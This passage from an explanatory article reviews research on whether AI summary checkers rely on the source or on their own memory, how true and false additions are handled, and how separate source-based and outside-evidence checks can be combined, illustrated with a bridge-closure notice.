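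Researchers who pick the checker that agrees most with such labels may therefore pick one that misses more errors. A checker trained on the labels could learn the same leniency. *Averaging Bias* makes both points and adds that agreement with people measures how closely a checker imitates them, not how well it applies the strict definition.

One remedy is to label each claim separately and then apply the strict rule. This takes longer, but it also shows which claim caused a summary to fail.

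### Passing a claim from memory

A checker may pass a claim because the fact was in its training data, as with the 1931 opening date. An ordinary test won't reveal this if the source also supports the true claims in the test, because the checker then reaches the same verdict whether it relies on its training or on the source.

*Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's verdicts depend on the evidence it is given. The model received a claim and a numbered list of sentences, gave a verdict and cited the sentences it had relied on. The researchers deleted those sentences and asked again, repeating this for four rounds. A checker that relies on the evidence should switch to "not enough information" once the evidence is gone.

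Many models did not change their verdict after losing the relevant sentence. For the claim that Queen is a British rock band formed in London, a model could keep its verdict and cite an unrelated sentence instead. The table gives results for FEVER, a collection of claims with evidence from Wikipedia. The last two columns show how much of its original accuracy each checker kept.

| Checker | Accuracy with all the evidence | Kept after one deletion | Kept after four |
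|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 56% | 32% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 87% | 45% | 22% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 83% | 33% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81% | 25% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 96% | 89% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, REAL training | 96% | 1% | 0% |

The two fine-tuned models had almost the same accuracy with all the evidence. After the first deletion of evidence, one kept 89% of that accuracy and the other kept 1%. A high score on a normal test therefore doesn't show that a checker uses the source.

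REAL, Deng and colleagues' method, trains the model on each claim twice, once with all the sentences and the right verdict, and once with the evidence removed and "not enough information" as the correct answer. Ordinary fine-tuning used only claims with their evidence present, so it did little to teach the model to answer "not enough information". The ordinarily fine-tuned model's 89% may reflect this gap as well as its memory.

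Memory does not account for all of the accuracy that the other models kept, either. A model may have cited only one of several sentences that supported the claim, leaving good evidence in the text for the next round. This would explain some of the remaining accuracy after one deletion, but it is a less likely explanation after four.

REAL also lowered accuracy on a set of claims about climate change. When given all the evidence, the model trained with REAL was right 75% of the time, compared with 84% after ordinary fine-tuning. The REAL model may have answered "not enough information" too often, or the other model may have got some answers right from memory rather than from the evidence.

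The models in this study are small or old, and the claims don't come from summaries, so the percentages may not apply to a current model checking a summary. A user can run a similar test on any checker by taking a summary, adding true facts that the source doesn't mention, and counting how many the checker accepts. The test works best on famous subjects, because the checker is most likely to know about them. The risk that a checker relies on its own knowledge instead of the source should be lower with private documents that the model can't have seen in training.

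### Helping people check the verdict

Verdicts can be wrong, so a person often has to decide whether to accept them. Some tools help by highlighting the relevant part of the source. In a 2020 study by Kryściński and colleagues, highlights cut the time to check a claim by about a fifth, but agreement between people stayed low.

Bao and colleagues built a similar aid for their annotators. When an annotator selected part of a summary, the tool highlighted the sentences in the passage that were closest to it in meaning. Searching for the same words often fails because current models reword so much. Bao and colleagues did not compare annotators with and without the tool, so its benefit is unknown, but annotators using it still agreed poorly in the first round.

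Newer checkers also explain their verdicts. Si and colleagues asked people to compare explanations by FaithLens and GPT-4o for 120 examples. People found FaithLens more informative in 47% of cases and GPT-4o in 12%, and rated the rest as ties. They found GPT-4o more readable in 23% of cases and FaithLens in 15%. The comparison did not test whether the explanations helped people notice a wrong verdict.

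Reading a model's reasoning does not settle every case. Seo and colleagues' reviewers had both the source and the model's reasoning and spent about four minutes on each example, but at first they agreed on only 52% of them.

A highlighted passage helps most when the claim contradicts it. For output B, a reader who sees "cracks in two of its six piers" beside "cracks in six piers" can find the mistake in seconds. For output C, the notice has no passage about the opening date to highlight, so the reader has to search it or trust the checker. In a long report, that search could take most of the time the tool was meant to save.

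Highlights can also mislead. The models in Deng and colleagues' test sometimes cited sentences that had nothing to do with the claim, so readers need to read the highlighted passage. If a tool shows evidence only for the claims it flags, readers may never look at the errors it missed, of which there were 25 in the 2,000-claim example.

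## When the two checks disagree

Internal and external checks can disagree even when both are done correctly. Output C gives 1931 as the year the Harbour Bridge opened, which is true but isn't in the notice, so it passes only the external check. Output D passes only the internal check, because its figure for the repairs, £4.2 million, matches the notice but is false.

### How often additions are true

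Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, studied 800 summaries that BART, a leading model at the time, generated from XSum articles. They picked out 2,838 names, places, dates and numbers, judged whether each one followed from the article, and looked up those that didn't on Wikipedia or Google.

| Item in the summary | Number | Share |
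|---|---|---|
| Follows from the article | 1,921 | 67.7% |
| Added and true | 441 | 15.5% |
| Added and false, or impossible to verify | 421 | 14.8% |
| Misrepresents the article | 55 | 1.9% |

One article about asylum seekers referred to him only as "Mr Juncker", but BART's summary called him "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". The added detail helps a reader who doesn't know the name, and Cao and colleagues argue that such additions can improve a summary.

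However, only 441 of the 862 additions were true, so an item known to be an addition had about an even chance of being right. Maynez and colleagues had found that over 90% of one model's extrinsic errors were false, but they judged the truth of whole summaries, not single items.

Cao and colleagues also tried to identify the true additions without a search. They estimated the probability of each item twice, once from the rest of the summary alone and once with the article included. False additions tended to have low probabilities both times. A classifier that used both probabilities and whether the item appeared in the article separated true items from false ones with 91% accuracy, compared with 81% for trusting only the items that appeared in the article.

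The classifier recognised only 56% of the false additions when it also had to separate additions from items that the article supported. Many of the true additions seemed to come from other BBC articles in the training data, so the method may work less well on unfamiliar subjects. A search is slower but gives the user a page to look at.

### Human and model summaries of research papers

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* shows how much true additions can affect a comparison between people and models. It compared existing human summaries of 11,499 texts with new ones by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5. Four scorers (FActScore, SAFE, VeriScore and FaStFact) split the summaries into claims and checked them, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. The main test let the scorers use both the source and the web. A second test let them use only the source and produced these average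 scores:

| Source texts | People | Five models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese web novels | 0.843 | 0.780 | +0.063 |
| Sets of news articles | 0.816 | 0.751 | +0.065 |
| Conference talks | 0.798 | 0.734 | +0.064 |
| EU legislation | 0.850 | 0.787 | +0.063 |
| Research papers, for lay readers | 0.689 | 0.741 | −0.052 |

With web evidence, the human score for research papers rose to about the level of the other datasets. People then led on all five.

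The paper's explanation is that human writers often add accurate background on purpose, while models more often invent things. A source-only check penalises both, so it lowers the human score more. The result for research papers fits the claim about human writers, because lay readers need background that such papers leave out.

The evidence that models mostly invent their additions is weaker. The researchers could have tested this by counting, separately for people and models, how many of the claims that failed against the source passed with web evidence. Instead, the paper relies on changes in the average scores and a small case study.

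In the case study, the five models each wrote an abstract of the paper itself, and the researchers found eight errors. Claude, for example, named the wrong measure of agreement between annotators and counted eight linguistic measures instead of seven. Six of the errors contradict the paper, and the other two add findings that it doesn't contain. None is useful background, which fits the explanation, but the models may have left background out because the prompt told them not to go beyond the paper.

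The human score may also have recovered because the human summaries of research papers were published news articles. A search for one of their claims could return the article itself or a copy of it, and the claim would then pass even if the journalist had made a mistake. The paper's description of the set-up doesn't mention a filter to prevent this. The models' summaries were new, so they could not benefit this way. This problem can't explain why people led on the other four datasets with web search turned off.

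### What the instructions allowed

The prompts for those four datasets told the models not to add information, while the prompt for research papers invited definitions and analogies. So human summaries fell behind only where the prompt allowed some additions. This supports the paper's explanation, but the people who wrote the original summaries never saw these prompts.

A science journalist can add much more than definitions, such as a quote from a scientist who had no part in the study or the price of a drug. Web evidence could confirm both, although the prompt for research papers doesn't call for either.

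Using web evidence can also allow additions that the instructions forbid to pass the check. The main test pooled the source and the web pages as evidence, so a true claim could pass without any support in the source. For example, a summary of an EU regulation might compare it with a directive that the regulation never mentions. The prompt rules out such comparisons, but this one would pass if a web page supported it.

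The paper defines a genuine hallucination as a claim that no credible source can verify. By that definition, the 1931 date is not a hallucination, even if the user asked for a summary based only on the notice.

The source-only scores suggest that models often broke the rule against additions. The average score on EU legislation was 0.787, so the checkers found no support in the document for roughly a fifth of the models' claims. Some of these failures are probably the checkers' mistakes, since about 15% of the claims in the official human summaries also failed. The scores with web evidence don't measure how often models broke the rule, because true additions pass that check.

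The human ratings of "faithfulness" have a similar problem. The guidelines defined faithfulness as factual accuracy and let annotators consult outside references for general knowledge that the source presupposes. A high rating therefore doesn't guarantee that the source contains every claim in the generated text.

The researchers did collect 120 new summaries that would allow a fairer comparison, 24 for each dataset, written by 81 people using the same prompts as the models. On research papers, annotators rated these summaries 0.45 points above the models' for faithfulness on a five-point scale, compared with a lead of 0.37 for the published articles. But for the new summaries, the paper reports only ratings. A source-only check would show whether people still score below the models when both follow the same instructions.

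### Explanations in medical summaries

PlainQAFact, a checker by You and Guo, is designed for summaries that are supposed to contain explanations. A small classifier first sorts the sentences into simplifications of the scientific abstract and added explanations. The checker then compares answers to questions about each sentence, much as QAGS does. For simplifications, it looks for answers only in the abstract, while for explanations it also searches medical textbooks and StatPearls, a clinical reference work.

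You and Guo tested it on the 200 human-written summaries in their collection and on 200 copies in which GPT-4o had introduced errors. The table shows the percentage of the time that the checker would score an accurate text above an altered one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Text checked | Abstract only | Textbooks and StatPearls only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | 72.7 | 75.4 | 81.0 |
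| Whole summaries | 94.3 | 94.8 | 96.4 |

Outside evidence helped most with explanations, though the abstract was still useful for them. Searching for evidence on every sentence, without sorting the sentences first, lowered the score for whole summaries to 93.2, which is worse than using the abstract alone. Extra evidence can therefore do harm when the source already settles a claim.

The sorting step can make mistakes too. In one case, the right answer to a question was "pregnancy", but the checker found "cycle control" in the abstract. You and Guo suspect that the classifier put the sentence in the wrong group. In other cases, the search returned irrelevant passages or the evidence didn't answer the question.

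The high scores for whole summaries also come from an easy test, because GPT-4o had altered every sentence in the false copies. On FareBio, a set of summaries written by language models, PlainQAFact scored 66.1, while GPT-4o scored 75.7 and an older checker, QuestEval, scored 86.4. You and Guo attribute part of the drop to FareBio's incomplete labels and small number of flawed summaries.

PlainQAFact combines the scores for simplifications and explanations into a weighted average, so eight simplifications that average 0.9 can hide two explanations that average 0.1. Reporting the two scores separately would reveal the low score for explanations.

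### When the source is false

A model that follows a false source will repeat its error, while a model that relies on its own knowledge may correct it. *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) tested how models handle false sources. A language model wrote passages with made-up evidence for wrong answers to school science questions.

In one test question, a model is asked why a tree branch floats on water and told to use only a passage that describes wood as magnetic. The expected answer is that wood is magnetic, so a model that answers "wood is buoyant" is factually correct but fails the test.

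About 1,000 of the 4,900 problems contain a false passage. In another 2,400, the passage lacks the information needed, and the model should answer "unknown". In the remaining 1,500, the documents disagree, and the model should answer "conflict".

Ming and colleagues tested 18 models released by September 2024. The best model from each of seven organisations scored between 30.3 and 76.8 out of 100 across all three kinds of problem combined. Larger models were not reliably more faithful. The combined score doesn't show how often models gave answers that contradicted a false passage, and newer models may behave differently.

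Making a model more factual doesn't necessarily solve this problem. *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch for LLMs?* (Bi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that better factuality can come with worse faithfulness to a supplied text. This may be because a model that relies more on its own knowledge is more likely to override the text.

Most users would probably prefer an answer that reports what the passage claims and warns that the claim is false. FaithEval could accept such an answer, because its scoring checks whether the expected answer appears anywhere in the response. But its instructions request only the exact answer, which discourages warnings.

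### Silent corrections

Suppose a model summarises the bridge notice and gives the repair cost as £2.4 million, which matches the contractor's invoice but not the notice. The accountant has the right number, but the press officer, who needs the figure printed in the notice, has the wrong one. Neither learns that the notice contains a misprint, so the council may never correct it.

Silent corrections can also introduce more errors than they remove. Suppose a set of documents contains 1,000 statements, 20 of them wrong. A model corrects 15 of the wrong ones but also changes 3% of the 980 correct ones, which adds about 29 new errors. The output then has about 34 errors instead of 20. With 15 successful corrections, the model reduces the number of errors only if it wrongly changes fewer than about 1.5% of the correct statements.

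The risk is greatest when a document reports something new. A model whose training data ended before March may have learned that the Harbour Bridge is open. If that information overrides the notice, the model could remove the closure from the text, even though the closure is the main point of the notice.

An open correction, which attributes each figure to its document, avoids most of these problems. If the user wants a summary with no outside information, the model can put the warning in a separate note.

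### Should a summary stay within its source?

Researchers disagree about whether a summary should ever add true information. Cao et al. and Maynez et al. accept additions that improve a summary. The benchmark by Jacovi et al. requires models to use only the supplied document.

The main argument for the strict rule is that a reader can trace every claim to the source. This is especially useful for contracts, laws and medical records, where a reader could mistake an added detail for part of the document.

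The argument for allowing additions is that many sources were not written for the person reading the summary. A faithful summary of a medical abstract may be of little use to a patient if it doesn't explain the terms.

The strict rule is the better default because users can ask for background if they want it, but can find unmarked additions only by reading the source. When a user asks for background, the model can mark what it added. Marking every explanation might make a leaflet tiresome to read, so a publisher could keep the marks in the editor's copy and remove them once someone has checked the additions.

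### Getting two verdicts from one model

A language model that checks a summary against its source has to notice when the source lacks a detail, even if the model knows that the detail is true. Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs' Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization*, tested this with 1,336 news summaries. They added nothing to about a third of the summaries and inserted a short description, either true or false, of a person, place or other named thing into each of the rest. In a story set in Belfast, for example, the true description was "a city of the United Kingdom" and the false one was "a city in America".

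The judge had to decide whether each summary contained no addition, a true addition or a false one. On an F1 score that weighted the three categories equally, random guessing got 0.32, and GPT-4o got 0.46 when it had only the article and its own knowledge. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step made almost no difference.

The researchers then examined 30 of GPT-4o's mistakes. In 19 of them, the model found no addition in the summary, either because it relied on its own knowledge or because it treated the inserted text as coming from the article.

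GPT-4o did best, at 0.50, when it first compared each claim with the article, then worked out what was missing and searched for that. This order corrected 11 of the 19 mistakes, while searching the article and the background information at the same time corrected nine. Checking the source first therefore seems to help, but the difference is small. Across all the methods that Qi and colleagues compared, those that were better at detecting true additions tended to make more mistakes on the other two categories.

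The result also depended on the background information, which GPT-4o had written from memory. The researchers used it because a search of Wikipedia had found relevant information for only 55% of the named people, places and other things. When they replaced GPT-4o's text with information from the Wikidata database, the score of a smaller model, Llama 3 8B, fell from 0.46 to 0.31, which is no better than guessing.

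The test has no cases like output D. Qi and colleagues assumed that the news articles were true, so a claim could not be both faithful and false. A judge could get a perfect score on this test and still accept the misprinted repair cost.

### Documents, memory and search

A combined check needs a model that can both keep to a document and use a search engine well. Cheng and colleagues tested the same 15 models on documents, memory, and questions that required a web search. The table shows where six of them ranked.

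| Model | Documents | Memory | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1st | 2nd | 13th |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2nd | 9th | 15th |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4th | 1st | 1st |
| GPT-5 mini | 7th | 14th | 7th |
| Grok 4 | 10th | 3rd | 3rd |
| o3 | 14th | 4th | 4th |

Across all 15 models, the correlation between rankings is 0.28 for documents and memory, 0.23 for memory and search, and 0.04 for documents and search. With so few models, none of these correlations is clearly different from zero. A model's rank on documents therefore barely predicts its rank on search.

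Some of the differences come from how Cheng and colleagues built the tests. They removed every search question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching, which probably contributed to its last place. GPT-5 mini ranked 14th on memory mainly because it declined to answer 68% of the questions. It was right on about half of those it answered, and would rank seventh by that measure.

Although these tests measured how well the models answer questions rather than check claims, the results are a good reason to test each stage of a combined check separately and, if necessary, use a different model for each.

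### Combining the two checks

A simple way to combine the checks is to compare every claim with the source, look for outside evidence on the unsupported ones, and report both verdicts. This works for output C. The notice supports the March closure but not the 1931 opening date, so the checker looks up the date and finds it in the city's building records. The editor can then see that the date is true but was not in the notice.

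The same procedure fails on output D. The notice supports the £4.2 million figure, so the checker never looks for other evidence and the misprint goes unnoticed. A better procedure has four steps:

1. Compare each claim with the source alone.
2. Look for outside evidence on unsupported claims, and on contradicted ones in case the model has corrected the source.
3. Look for outside evidence on supported claims that the reader will treat as facts, unless someone has already verified them or the source is the authority on the matter.
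4. Report the two verdicts separately, with the evidence for each.

The table applies this procedure to C and D, and to the silent correction.

| Claim | Notice | Outside evidence | What the editor can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| C: The bridge closed in March. | Supported | Not needed to report the notice | Keep it |
| C: The bridge opened in 1931. | Unsupported | Supported by building records | Keep it if the instructions allow background |
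| D: Repairs will cost £4.2 million. | Supported | Contradicted by the invoice | Attribute the figure to the notice and ask the council about it |
| Correction: Repairs will cost £2.4 million. | Contradicted | Supported by the invoice | Report both figures with their sources |

If the checker accepted support from either the notice or outside evidence, it would mark all four claims *supported*. The editor would not learn that the date did not come from the notice or that the documents gave different costs.

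The third step doesn't require a search for every claim. In a summary with 20 claims, two of them unsupported, the checker might look up only those two and three supported figures that the reader plans to use. The supported claims most worth looking up are those where a mistake would do serious harm, such as a drug dose, a payment or a legal deadline.

The procedure can still fail at the first step if the checker approves the 1931 date from memory instead of checking it against the notice. Requiring the checker to quote the supporting passage makes this mistake easier to catch, because the notice has no passage about the opening.

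The outside evidence also has to be independent of the source. A search for the repair cost might find three local news reports that all give £4.2 million because their writers copied it from the notice. The checker would then mark output D as supported twice, and the misprint would look more reliable. The invoice can reveal the mistake because the contractor didn't take the figure from the notice. However, the invoice may not be online, so someone may have to ask the council for it.
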